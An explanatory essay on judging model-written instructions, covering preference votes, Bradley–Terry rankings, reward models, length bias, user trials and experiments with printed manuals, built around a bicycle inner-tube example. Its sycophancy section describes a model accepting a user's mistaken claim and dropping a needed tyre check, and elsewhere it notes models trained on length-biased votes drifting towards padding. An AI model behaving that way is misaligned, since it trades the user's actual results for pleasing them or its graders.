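# How to judge model-written instructions without mistaking length or extra guidance for quality

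## How model-written instructions are compared, and why length can mislead

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to a request. Many requests are for step-by-step instructions, such as how to descale a kettle or change a tyre. Each request has many possible replies, and the people who build and test language models usually ask a judge which ones are better.

Evaluators want to know how helpful the instructions are, meaning how much they improve the reader's results in correctness, time and errors. But the judge gives a preference, choosing the response that seems better, normally after reading the responses without doing the task. Preference often agrees with helpfulness. Length is one reason it sometimes doesn't, because a long, neatly formatted answer looks thorough whether or not anyone needs the extra text.

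### Pairwise comparison and its judges

In a pairwise comparison, a judge sees two responses to the same request and picks one or declares a tie. Most people find it easier to say which of two sets of instructions they would rather have than to decide whether one deserves six or seven out of ten. The main alternative is a rubric, a list of criteria that the judge marks as met or not met to produce a score.

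Sometimes the judges are the users themselves. Arena is a public website that ranks language models by votes. According to Arena's *How It Works*, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one before learning which models wrote them. Arena also shares some of this feedback with the developers. Users have the advantage of judging answers to their own requests, but they can vote before trying the instructions, as when someone asks how to mend a puncture and votes a minute later.

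Developers also pay annotators to compare pairs of responses to other people's requests, usually without a bicycle on which to try the instructions. An expert, here a bicycle mechanic, will catch errors that annotators miss, though years of practice can make it hard to see what a beginner finds difficult. Models now do much of the judging. A model judge is a language model asked to score or compare responses. A reward model is trained on past preferences to score any response, and developers use its scores to train other models. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) treat both as cheap substitutes for human preference and warn that both can favour surface features, such as length, over substance.

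### From choices to rankings and training signals

A pile of separate choices is not yet a ranking. The usual way to turn it into one is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that statisticians have long applied to sports and that Arena's *FAQ* names as the basis of its leaderboard. In the notation of Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, each competitor $i$ has a strength $\gamma_i > 0$, and the probability that $i$ beats $j$ is

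$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_i - u_j)}}, \qquad u_i = \log \gamma_i .$$

The second form uses the logarithm of strength, the utility $u_i$, so that only the difference between two utilities matters.

Suppose judges compare two sets of instructions, X and Y, 100 times and choose Y 75 times. The best estimate is that Y is three times as strong as X. If X has a strength of 1 and Y a strength of 3, the formula gives Y a $3/(3+1) = 0.75$ probability of winning, and the utilities are 0 and about 1.10. Strengths of 10 and 30 would fit equally well. If a third set, Z, beats X in 60 of 100 comparisons, its estimated strength is 1.5. The formula then gives Y a probability of $3/(3+1.5)$, or about 0.67, of beating Z, even though no judge has compared the two. Such indirect estimates let a leaderboard rank dozens of language models without comparing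 every pair equally often. Each vote on a pair of answers counts as a match between the two models that wrote them.

Training uses the same formula but replaces each competitor's fixed utility with a reward function $r$, which takes a request and a response and returns a number. Developers adjust $r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, and can then use it to score responses that no judge has seen. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains the language model to produce responses with higher scores. Direct preference optimization trains the language model on the pairs themselves, with no separate reward model. *Users as Annotators* (2025) traces both methods back to Bradley–Terry.

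The formula doesn't account for why a response won. Y's utility is 1.10 whether it won its 75 comparisons because it got more people back on the road or because it was longer. If it won because of length, a language model trained on those choices will drift towards longer responses.

The formula also assumes that all judges share the same preferences. Suppose 80 of 100 novices prefer Z to X, while 80 of 100 experienced readers prefer X to Z. Pooled together, Z and X have 100 wins each, so the model predicts that a reader has a 50% chance of preferring either one, which is wrong for both groups. Fang and colleagues discuss mixture versions that allow several hidden groups of judges, each with its own utilities, but note that these are notoriously hard to analyse. For instructions, it is simpler to decide beforehand who the reader is.

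### Four versions of one set of instructions

A bicycle's inner tube is the inflatable rubber ring inside the tyre. Suppose someone asks a language model how to replace a punctured one, and has the right new tube to hand. Version A of the reply is short and correct:

1. Take the wheel off the bicycle and let all the air out of the tube.
2. Push both edges of the tyre (the beads) in towards the middle of the rim. Starting opposite the valve, lift one bead over the rim with tyre levers, and pull out the tube.
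3. Take the tyre off. Look over the tread, then feel carefully around the inside for a thorn, a nail or glass, and remove whatever you find.
4. Fit one bead back on the rim. Put just enough air in the new tube for it to hold its shape, pass its valve straight through the hole and tuck the tube into the tyre.
5. Starting opposite the valve, work the other bead over the rim with your thumbs.
6. Inflate to the pressure marked on the side of the tyre and put the wheel back.

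These steps condense two guides, Park Tool's *Tire and Tube Removal and Installation* and Cycling UK's *How to fix a puncture on a road bike and mountain bike*.

Version B contains all of A and is about three times as long. It explains the three common types of valve, compares several tyre levers and multi-tools, and recommends adding a keyring light to the repair kit and checking the tyre pressures weekly. It has headings and bold type. Everything in it is true, and most of it is typical of real cycling guides.

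Version C is as long and polished as B, but it leaves out the check in step 3 and goes straight from removing the old tube to fitting the new one. Park Tool warns that the nail or piece of glass that caused the flat may still be in the tyre, so a reader can follow every step of C perfectly and soon have a second puncture.

Version D adds two checkpoints to A, both before the final inflation. A checkpoint is a sentence explaining how to tell whether a step worked, or how to recover if it didn't. In the first, the reader stops pumping while the tyre is still soft and looks around both sides for any tube caught between tyre and rim. If some shows, the reader lets the air out and refits that part. In the second, the reader checks that the thin moulded line on the tyre follows the rim evenly all the way round. If it doesn't, the reader lets a little air out, eases the high spots down and pulls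 the low spots up. D is about 50% longer than A.

Which instructions should win depends on the reader. A novice at a task lacks the knowledge or practice it normally draws on, so a surgeon may well be a novice at using a tyre lever. D should win for a novice, who could follow A faithfully, still trap the tube, and not learn of the mistake until the new tube failed. A should come second, ahead of B, which gives the same steps at three times the length. C should come last.

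A should work best for practised cyclists, with D close behind. They make both checks out of habit, so D takes a few extra seconds and adds nothing. C would do them little harm either, since they would feel around the inside of the tyre anyway. But this makes them awkward judges of C, because they may supply the missing step from memory without noticing.

A judge who has never changed a tube has the opposite problem and can't tell when a step is missing. B and C look alike on the page, even though C leaves out a necessary sentence. D's advantage is just as hard to see, because it concerns mistakes the reader hasn't made yet. Even trying the instructions once could mislead, since C works whenever the thorn has already fallen out. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) reports that some flaws in model-written plans surfaced only when people followed them.

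Comparing the versions also isolates what a judge responds to. B and C are a counterfactual pair, which means two responses made to differ in one feature and otherwise kept as similar as possible. They differ in the tyre check. A and D are another such pair and differ in the checkpoints.

### What makes an answer longer

Elaboration is any text that supports, clarifies or further specifies the main points. Calling it "detailed" or "verbose" means judging it before looking at what it contains, and a longer answer may contain four quite different things.

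Sometimes the additional text is substance that the shorter answer should have had. Adding the missing tyre check to C makes it longer, but that extra length is not a fault. Other text is useful support, which a competent reader could manage without but which helps the intended reader do the task more reliably, as D's checkpoints do for a novice. B's product advice and weekly routine are optional extras, which are true but not needed for the task. Padding is text that could be cut without any loss to the intended reader, such as a compliment on the question or a closing paragraph that repeats the six steps.

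An optional extra differs from padding in that some readers would find it useful. A cyclist packing for a tour, for example, might want B's kit list. Whether something is an extra or useful support can depend on the situation of the person asking. B's paragraph on valves would help if that person still had to buy the tube, because the valve has to fit the hole in the rim.

This is why counting surplus words works better for some requests than for others. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) defines a minimal sufficient answer as the shortest response that is still correct, clear and sufficient for a typical user, and measures how many characters a model adds beyond it. The paper restricts the measure to requests for which a short answer is plainly enough, such as the capital of Australia or a one-line computer command, so nearly everything beyond the baseline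 is surplus. Instructions for a physical task have no such baseline until we specify the reader. A is sufficient for the practised cyclist, but the shortest sufficient answer for the novice may well be D. Counting characters beyond A would treat D's checkpoints as surplus, just like B's shopping advice.

### Flattery and polish

Sycophancy means saying what pleases the listener at the expense of what is true or useful. Dictionary definitions, several of which are collected in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), centre on insincere praise of the powerful. Researchers on language models have broadened the term to include agreement with a user's mistaken beliefs and much else, so that experts now disagree about what it covers. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 106 experts, who agreed about open flattery and deference to the user's views but were divided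 over behaviours such as softened feedback. Even flattery and deference are distinct, since a model can praise without agreeing, as *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) points out. Whether praise is excessive also depends partly on the user's expected ability.

Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, offer a stricter test, under which a friendly tone alone does not count as sycophancy. The user must give a cue, such as a stated belief, the response must shift towards it, and the shift must make the response less grounded in truth, evidence or proper correction.

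Suppose a user writes, "The tyre is fine, I only need to swap the tube." If the model accepts this without question and drops the tyre check, the result is version C, and all three conditions hold. Another user might ask the plain question and get the same version C because the model left the step out. That answer is just as bad, but it is not sycophantic because the user gave no cue. Version B is also not sycophantic in this strict sense, because it doesn't defer to a user's belief and contains nothing false.

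B can still win by pleasing the judge. This wider fault is called length bias, or verbosity bias, and it is a judge's tendency to favour the longer response beyond what its content justifies. Layout and confident phrasing can sway a judge in much the same way. Because sycophancy is a property of the response rather than the judge, a developer could remove every compliment and false agreement from a model's answers without changing B or reducing its advantage.

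### Two opposite errors

An evaluator can reward length that does not help. Preferring B to A is a mild error, since B's reader loses only some time. Preferring C to A is worse, because C's polish hides a missing step. Medical answers show the same pattern. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the clinical answers that won comparisons were longer than those that lost, but no safer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), longer medical answers generally got better marks than shorter answers to the same question.

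An evaluator can also penalise useful length by treating every additional sentence as waste. A judge who prefers A to D on a novice's behalf makes this mistake. Automated judges can make it too. Four of the five reward models in *One Bias After Another* (2026) picked the correct solution to a maths problem less often when it was the wordy one. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that model judges differ, with several favouring mere expansion and one slightly disfavouring it.

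Most attempted remedies try to remove the reward for length that adds nothing. LMSYS (2024), the research group from which Arena grew, described the problem as a contest between a terse model with accurate answers and a weaker one with long, well-formatted answers. One remedy is length control, which estimates statistically how a comparison would have come out if the two responses had been equally long. A cruder one is to deduct points for every word. This penalizes B more than D, but it also penalizes D for its two checkpoints, which are the only sentences that distinguish D from A and the reason a novice should have D.

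## Testing instructions by having people follow them

The most direct way to find out which instructions help more is to give each reader one version at random and see how well they do the task. If readers chose for themselves, the people who took version A of the inner-tube instructions would probably be better at bike repair than the people who took D, and A would look better than it is. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a later difference in success, time or errors comes from either the instructions or luck. Differences due to luck tend to get smaller as more people take part.

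Trials in which people follow the instructions are rarer than preference votes because they are slow and researchers have to pay the participants. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, by Nishant Balepur and colleagues, is especially informative because the same people chose between sets of instructions and then used them.

### The Planorama experiment

Balepur and colleagues built a website, Planorama, where 126 people from university courses and online forums answered 300 questions with the help of short step-by-step instructions, which the paper calls plans. Half of the questions were school mathematics problems, and half were trivia questions that need several facts in a row, such as how many stars are on the flag of the country where the "Wrecking Ball" singer's spouse is a citizen. The researchers kept only questions that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had answered wrongly on its own,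 and corrected faulty questions and answers by hand.

Four models from 2024 wrote the plans, two for each question and 600 in all. The models were prompted to make the two plans differ in strategy, detail and number of steps, and not to reveal the final answer or the result of any step. A typical plan had about three steps.

In each round, a user read the question and both plans, then picked the plan that seemed more likely to lead to a quick, correct answer, or declared a tie. Whatever the user picked, Planorama then assigned one of the two plans at random and showed its steps one at a time, beside a calculator for mathematics or a Wikipedia search for trivia. Users who answered wrong could keep trying until 180 seconds had passed, but only the first answer counted towards accuracy. Users made 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 executions, where an execution is one user's attempt at one question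 with one plan. About a third of users made no comparisons, and their results were similar, so choosing first doesn't seem to have changed how people performed.

### A helpfulness score that allows for skill

On average, only eight or nine people tried each plan, so a plan would look better than it was if those people happened to be good at mathematics. Nobody could try both plans for the same question, because the first attempt would give away the answer.

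The researchers dealt with this through item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the skill of each test-taker and the difficulty of each test item together. In Planorama an item is a question combined with one of its two plans. The probability that user $j$ gets item $i$ right at the first try is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_i(\theta_j - \beta_i)}} .$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the user's skill and $\beta_i$ is the item's difficulty. When the two are equal, the user has a 50% chance of succeeding. The discrimination $a_i$ sets how steeply that chance rises with skill. If $a_i$ is 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with the user and the item as the two competitors.

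Suppose plans X and Y answer the same question, X has a difficulty of −0.5 and Y a difficulty of 0.5, and both have a discrimination of 1. A user with a skill of 0 succeeds 62% of the time with X and 38% of the time with Y. But if X happens to go to weak users with a skill of −1, and Y to strong users with a skill of 1, the rates swap, and Y looks better on a plain average. Item response theory can correct for this because it estimates each user's skill from all the questions that user tried, about 35 on average.

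A second formula brings in speed:

$$\log t_{ij} = \mu_0 + a_i(\beta_i - \theta_j) + \text{noise},$$

where $t_{ij}$ is the time taken and $\mu_0$ is a baseline. Difficult items take longer and skilled users take less time. Each formula rescales the same underlying difficulty, so a plan gets a low difficulty, and counts as helpful, when people using it are both right and fast. Since the two plans in a pair share a question, the gap between their difficulties reflects the plans.

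The method predicts accuracy better than speed. When the researchers fitted it to the first 80% of each user's attempts and then predicted the rest, its predictions became slightly worse for accuracy and much worse for time. Their main result doesn't depend on the method, because simple averages of accuracy and time led to the same conclusion.

### Preferred plans and helpful plans

The researchers measured how often different methods of choosing between two plans would have picked the one that helped users more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. One alternative to asking users was to have an agent try both plans. The agent was a program in which GPT-4o carried out the steps with similar tools.

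| Way of choosing | Mathematics | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Users' majority preference | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Six reward models | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |
| Better result for the GPT-4o agent | 57.3% | 62.7% |

Nothing reached 63%. With 150 questions in each subject, sampling error alone makes each percentage uncertain by about eight points either way, so the users' 55.7% could come from guessing or from a modest ability to spot the better plan.

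The helpfulness label is also noisy. If one plan would lead 70% of all users to the right answer and its rival 60%, and nine people try each, the better plan comes out ahead only about two-thirds of the time, counting ties as half. A judge who always picked the better plan would therefore appear to be right only about two-thirds of the time. Timing data reduce the noise somewhat, but not enough for anyone to have scored 100% in this table.

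A second comparison avoids most of that trouble because it pools a large number of attempts instead of labelling each pair from a handful. Planorama assigned plans without regard to the users' picks, so people sometimes worked with the plan they had preferred and sometimes with the other. They were about equally accurate and fast either way. This result also answers the objection that users disagree because each knows what suits them personally. If that were so, they should have done better with their own choice. The comparison would have shown a large advantage, though it could have missed a small one.

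Users preferred plans with fewer steps and fewer words per step. The reward models and the GPT-4o judge, analysed together, favoured more steps in trivia, but the number of steps had no detectable effect on their choices in mathematics. Length bias therefore has no fixed direction, and a correction that suits one group of judges could make another group's verdicts worse.

Users preferred shorter plans, and in trivia, plans with fewer steps did help more. In mathematics, helpfulness had no detectable connection with the number of steps, word overlap with the question, variety of vocabulary or readability. Together, such surface features accounted for 12% to 14% of the variation in users' preferences and 37% to 58% of the variation in the models' preferences, but at most 5% of the variation in how much the plans helped.

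Balepur and colleagues also read all 129 cases in which most users had preferred the less helpful plan. In one mathematics question, the first plan looked neatly structured but led to a wrong answer. Every user chose it over the second plan, which was correct but ended with an unnecessary instruction to round the result. An evaluator looking for padding could easily have made the same choice, because the unnecessary step is the easiest thing to notice.

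Familiarity also misled people. One question described a basketball player who scored 345 points in 15 games, with four free throws and five two-point shots in each game, and asked for her average number of three-point shots per game. Most users preferred the plan that worked with season totals and divided by 15 at the end, but only 30% of those who followed it got the right answer. Everyone who followed the other plan succeeded. It divided first to get 23 points a game, then subtracted the 14 points from free throws and two-point shots and divided the remaining 9 by 3.

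### Correct steps badly carried out

The researchers then examined 100 failed attempts by people and the GPT-4o agent to follow the least helpful plans. Most failures came from mistakes in carrying out correct steps. One step was to multiply the price per letter by the number of letters in "Jessica", and the user multiplied by six instead of seven. Other failures came from ambiguous wording. For example, users mistook a step that described two calculations in one sentence for a single calculation.

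This matters for judging extra guidance. A trapped inner tube is the same kind of failure, and a proofreader could check that every step of version A is true without learning how often people following it trap the tube.

Planorama cannot show whether checkpoints would have helped many of these users recover from mistakes, because the models were prompted not to reveal the result of any step. This ruled out one of the most obvious kinds of checkpoint, a sentence such as "you should now have 14."

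### How far the result carries

The researchers chose mathematics and trivia because the questions have a single right answer that a computer can check within three minutes. Physical tasks are harder to check. Planorama users also found out at once when an answer was wrong and could try again, whereas a cyclist who has pinched an inner tube may not find out until the next day.

Planorama also showed the steps one at a time, which keeps the reader of a long plan from losing their place and makes skimming harder. A printed page does neither, so we can learn little from Planorama about the difference between A and B, where B's shopping advice gets in the way of the steps. Its plans were short and came from models now at least two generations out of date. Newer models may write plans with fewer flaws, but that wouldn't by itself make the remaining flaws easier for a reader to see.

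Readers' preferences may also matter in their own right. A reader might choose a slower method because it teaches something, or abandon instructions that are effective but unpleasant to read. The researchers accept this, and warn that optimising only for measured success could become paternalistic. Their evidence counts against using preference as a stand-in for helpfulness, but it doesn't show whether readers should be given the instructions they prefer.

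Experiments from 2026 found similar gaps in other settings, with some exceptions. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) taught 400 adults to write equations for fencing problems. After each attempt, one group saw only the correct answer. A second group also got a general explanation, and a third got both of these plus a personal explanation from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. A fourth group chatted with the same model, whose questions led them towards the answer.

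Participants in the three groups with explanations rated their feedback as more effective than participants who saw only the answer did, by a moderate 0.45 standard deviations. Their test scores were not reliably higher, though the trial could have missed a small benefit. The question-and-answer group rated their feedback above the written explanations and also scored nine percentage points higher on the questions closest to what they had practised. That advantage was barely statistically significant and did not extend to other questions, but ratings and scores agreed in this case, so ratings have some value.

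Reading instructions without following them seems to be a weak basis for rating them. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) compared readers' opinions of advice with those of experts. Readers found the answers that experts considered flawed no harder to follow than the perfect ones, and were no less confident about following them.

Using a model before judging it does not guarantee a better judgment. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) told 162 people that they would be using a stronger model, a weaker model or the model they really had, then had them complete three tasks with it. Changes in their opinion of the model depended on whether it had met expectations and how confident they felt, and had almost nothing to do with the quality of their work. That quality, as scored by a model judge, depended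 on the real model and not on its description.

### Ratings from people who are cooking and repairing

*Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from outside the laboratory. It analyses 30,000 conversations, collected over 12 months, in which an assistant on Amazon's Alexa devices talked people through recipes and do-it-yourself jobs. Users rated about 5,000 of these conversations from 1 to 5.

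Users who got further through a task gave higher ratings on average, but progress was a weak predictor of individual ratings. The average was 3.05 among users who never started a task, 3.84 among those who did and 4.17 among those who finished. Still, many users were unhappy after getting a long way or content after getting nowhere, and the correlation between rating and progress was only 0.26, where 1 is a perfect match. No other feature of the conversations correlated more strongly with ratings.

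This result should be treated with some caution as evidence about instructions. The assistant mostly presented text that people had written, since the recipes came from Whole Foods Market and the repair guides from WikiHow. "Finished" meant reaching the last step in the conversation, so a user could finish a recipe and still ruin the dish. Users also chose whether to continue and whether to leave a rating. A pleasant assistant may have kept people going, or success may have put them in a good mood.

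The researchers also asked three annotators to read 100 of the conversations and rate them as the user would have. With the ratings reduced to positive or negative, the annotators agreed with each other 80% of the time but with the users only 61% of the time. They were also stricter, with an average rating of 2.7 compared with the users' 3.4. Agreement among annotators is a common check on the quality of ratings, but here it would have missed that the annotators shared a standard that differed from that of the users in the kitchen.

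### Success that leaves a need unmet

Measures of task success can also miss whether the user's needs were met. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 806 tasks in areas such as coding, tutoring and customer service. It gave each task to several simulated users with different needs, then scored the task and the needs separately. In coding, 43.8% of the conversations that produced a working program left at least one of the user's stated needs partly or wholly unmet. Among simulated users who wanted plain language, the figure was 66.7%. In one case, the program worked and the worked example reached the right number, but the user had asked for an explanation of a key step and that explanation was wrong.

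Similarly, someone who asks for help with a flat tyre and writes "I want to understand this so I can do it alone next time" may end up with a sound tyre but not know why the old tube failed. A trial that only checks the tyre would count this as a complete success. If the request says the person wants to learn, the evaluator should measure that too, perhaps by asking them to do the job a week later without instructions.

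The exact figures are less trustworthy than the distinction they illustrate, because language models played the users and did much of the scoring. The main judge was OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, and OpenAI models took the top four places for meeting users' needs. Model judges are known to favour their own writing, so part of that lead may reflect the judge's bias.

Simulated users are poor substitutes for people in a trial, even though they cost less and never tire. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, showed little realistic frustration and gave more positive feedback than the people did. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated users made assistants look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard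 ones, so subtracting a fixed amount would not correct the scores.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people in the United Kingdom to use either one of three older models or whatever source they would normally use at home, and asked them to work out what was wrong in a medical scenario. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using those models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, a worse result than the group without them. Users left out symptoms and often failed to take up a correct suggestion already on the screen. Simulated patients scored higher than the real participants, and their results were only weakly related to the human ones.

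### Choosing what to measure

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether version D, with its checkpoints, helps novices more than version A does. Each participant gets one of the two versions, a wheel with a flat tyre, a new tube and some tyre levers. Every tyre should have a thorn in it, so that skipping the tyre check can lead to a punctured new tube. The next morning, an inspector who does not know which version each participant had checks that the thorn is gone, the tyre is still hard and the tube is not caught under the bead.

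A participant's report that a task is done doesn't show that it was done correctly. In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (2026), participants completed 37 of 59 tasks repairing faulty database queries, but only 24 of the 37 solutions were correct. Participants' ratings of their own performance are no more reliable. In *AssemblyLens* (2026), blind and partially sighted participants assembled furniture from specially designed instructions, and those who ended with faulty furniture still rated their own performance fairly high.

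Success, errors and time need separate measurements because one can improve while another stays the same or gets worse. *TanCRAFT* (2026) tested ways of warning people during an assembly task. People who had continuous feedback made the fewest mistakes and succeeded as often as those who got warnings based on predicted mistakes, but they took longer and found the work more demanding. A single combined score would have hidden these differences. D might well have a similar effect on a cyclist, who would pinch fewer tubes but take an extra minute.

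If a task is very hard, completion is almost useless as a measure. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) followed 153 novices through eight weeks of laboratory work, half of them with access to language models. Only four people in one group and five in the other completed the core sequence of tasks, too few to detect anything but an enormous difference between the groups. The researchers had also set intermediate milestones, and they learned more from participants' progress through these. For replacing a tube, the milestones might be getting the old tube out, finding the thorn and seating the new tube. A small pilot will show whether nearly everyone succeeds or nearly everyone fails before the evaluator pays for hundreds of participants.

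The evaluator should write down the main outcome measure before the test begins. Otherwise, they could easily measure six things and report only the one on which their favoured version won.

### Time limits and unfinished attempts

A tight time limit penalises D because its checkpoints take seconds and the test ends before they can save any time. With no limit, a few determined people will keep working until they succeed, whichever version they have. The limit should match the real situation as far as possible. Half an hour is reasonable for someone changing their first inner tube at home, and much less for someone at the roadside in the rain. *Generative Tutorial* (2026), which also concerned physical tasks, set no limit and asked people to work at a normal pace with both speed and quality in mind.

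People who run out of time or give up should stay in the results. If novices abandon version B because they can't find the steps among the product advice, dropping them would hide a fault of B. Hong and colleagues counted participants who left early as not completing the work.

Average times among successful readers have a similar flaw. If D helps some slow, hesitant novices who would have failed with A, their long times will raise D's average, and D will look slower because it helped more people. Planorama's time formula uses only correct answers, so it can have this problem. A better method is survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study the time until an event such as recovery or death. It includes unfinished attempts by recording that the reader had not succeeded by the end of the period, so no finishing time has to be invented. Video can also show why readers were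 delayed. *Lost in Instructions* (2026) followed blind users with product manuals and AI-rewritten instructions, and coded how much of each person's time went on layout problems, AI failures and other obstacles.

### Who takes part, and how often

Novices and experienced cyclists need separate groups, each with its own random assignment, because pooled results can mislead just as pooled votes can. Self-rated experience is a poor way to sort people. Asher and colleagues gave everyone a test problem first, paid and dismissed the 470 people who solved it, and taught only the rest. In a tyre trial, a practical test would spoil the results by giving novices practice, so the screening would have to rely on a few questions about past repairs or on asking people to pick out the bead and the valve in a photograph.

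Each participant should do a given task only once, because a novice who has already changed one tube has had some practice and knows about the thorn in the tire. In *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (2025), 12 people repeated the same task with no help, with paper instructions and with an AI assistant. The researchers then had to separate first attempts from later ones, because any improvement could have come from practice rather than the guidance.

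The same person can still test more than one version if each comes with a different task. *Generative Tutorial* had 24 people do four tasks once each, two under each kind of guidance. It assigned three people to each of eight combinations of task order and guidance order, which spread the effects of practice and fatigue evenly across both kinds of guidance. This design also lets the evaluator compare each person's results under both conditions.

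Participants shouldn't know which model wrote their instructions or which version is supposed to be the improvement. Given the results of Morabito and colleagues, this matters most for any ratings the evaluator collects alongside the measured outcomes.

### How many people a trial needs

The necessary number depends mainly on the size of the difference that the evaluator wants to detect. Suppose 60% of novices succeed with A, and an improvement to 70% with D would be large enough to matter. The evaluator accepts a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none, and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. For two groups of equal size, the number in each is approximately

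$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} .$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The terms in square brackets measure how much results vary from person to person. With $p_1 = 0.7$ and $p_2 = 0.6$,

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.21 + 0.24)}{0.01} \approx 353 .$$

Slightly different versions of the formula give up to 356 people per group, so about 355 is a sensible target, or 710 in total. Repeating the trial with experienced cyclists would double the total. Showing that D helps novices more than it helps experienced cyclists takes even more people, because the evaluator is comparing two differences, each with its own uncertainty. If those differences are also ten points apart and success rates are similar, each of the four groups has to be about twice as large.

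The formula divides by the square of the difference, so small effects take many more people to detect. Detecting a rise from 60% to 80% takes about 80 people per group, while a rise from 60% to 65% takes nearly 1,500. A trial with 50 people per group would detect the ten-point improvement less than one time in five. If such a trial finds no significant difference between A and D, the evaluator has learned very little and can't conclude that the checkpoints are padding.

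When a study's design is too complicated for a sample-size formula, simulation can be used instead. Morabito and colleagues ran a pilot with 18 people, used the results to simulate many possible studies, and chose a sample of 162 participants for 80% power.

Even with three-minute questions, Planorama cost $4,000, and a trial with 710 punctured tyres would cost much more. Evaluators can't run a trial for every pair of answers a model produces. The money is best spent on a recurring question, such as whether checkpoints help novices. One task would not be enough, since the checkpoints in the tube instructions might be unusually good. The evaluator should therefore spread the participants over several tasks and change only the checkpoints in each, much as experimenters once varied the explanations in printed manuals.

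## What added explanation does in experiments with manuals

In the 1980s, many typists and clerks had to learn word processors and personal computers from printed manuals, and many struggled. It wasn't clear whether the manuals explained too much or too little. Researchers wrote competing versions, gave them to people who had never used the machine, and measured what those people could then do with it.

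Two of these projects had results that seem to conflict. At IBM, beginners did far better with a manual less than a quarter as long as the standard one, but at Carnegie Mellon University, beginners worked faster and made fewer errors after reading the longer of two manuals.

### The minimal manual

*The Minimal Manual* (Carroll, Smith-Kerker and colleagues, 1987) started from observations of people learning office computers from standard training manuals. These learners didn't much want to study. One flipped through the pages and remarked, "This is just information." Another said, "I want to do something, not learn how to do everything." They skipped sections that seemed irrelevant. When a preview mentioned a procedure, they often carried it out on the spot, which could leave the machine in the wrong state for the real exercise. Manual writers had often responded by adding text, such as a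 chapter on how to use the manual, but the added length gave people another reason not to read.

Carroll and colleagues instead shortened the manual for the Displaywriter, an IBM word processor. They cut the previews, reviews, repetition, drills, index and welcome chapter, leaving 45 pages.

In their first experiment, 10 people used this short manual and 9 used the standard one. All had done routine office work, but none had used this machine. They spent up to three eight-hour days in a mock office, where the phone rang and memos arrived for typing. They taught themselves from the manual and took eight practical tests along the way, during which they could still consult it.

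The group with the short manual needed 40% less time to learn and completed 2.7 times as many subtasks, such as underlining a phrase or moving a paragraph. The second figure overstates the difference in skill, because some people with the standard manual ran out of time before the later tests. On the first three tests, the group with the short manual completed 50% more subtasks. They also learned the advanced topics faster, even though both groups used the same additional manual for much of that material.

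The sample of nineteen people was small, and effectively even smaller because participants worked in groups of two or three. Everyone in a group had the same manual, and they sometimes solved problems together, so one quick learner could raise the whole group's scores. Small experiments that reach statistical significance also tend to exaggerate the size of an effect, so the direction of this result is more trustworthy than the figure of 2.7.

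The second experiment had 32 participants, who each spent a day at the machine with an observer beside them. Half of them studied the manual for three hours and had two separate hours for the tasks. The other half started on the tasks immediately and learned as they went, with five hours in all. The average numbers of subtasks completed were:

| | Short manual | Standard manual |
|---|---|---|
| Studied the manual first | 11.4 | 4.8 |
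| Started on the tasks at once | 13.6 | 11.0 |

Overall, the short manual's readers completed 58% more subtasks, and most of that lead came from the people who studied first. This pattern could be luck, since each cell had only eight people and the statistical test did not show that the two gaps differed. But someone with a flat tyre and model-written instructions is more like the people in the bottom row, who had a job in front of them and could skip whatever didn't help with it. Surplus text may therefore hinder that reader less than the overall figures suggest.

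### What changed besides the length

Carroll and colleagues changed more than the manual's length, so their results don't show that shortness alone makes a manual better. Readers of the short manual created their first document on page 7, compared with page 70 in the standard manual. The topics also had different names, such as "Printing Something on Paper" instead of "Menus, Messages, and Helps." A beginner who wanted to remove a blank line could look up "Deleting Blank Lines" without knowing that the machine stored the line as a carrier return control character.

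The short manual also contained help that the standard one lacked, much of it as checkpoints. One line read "Can you find this prompt on the screen?", followed by the prompt's wording. A reader who couldn't find it knew that something had gone wrong. The most likely mistakes and their remedies were listed underneath. A reader who had typed the wrong letter could backspace over it, but one who had also pressed Enter had to hold down one key and press another to get back to the menu. The standard manual didn't mention how to recover from one common mistake, mistyping a diskette name, which left the machine waiting for a diskette that didn't exist.

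Error recovery mattered because participants in the second experiment spent almost half their time on it. The short manual targeted three frequent errors. Its readers made about 45 of these each, while readers of the standard manual made about 73. Total errors were only 20% lower with the short manual, and the difference was not statistically significant. This pattern suggests that the short manual's targeted help prevented those three errors, and gives less support to the idea that a short text makes people more careful in general.

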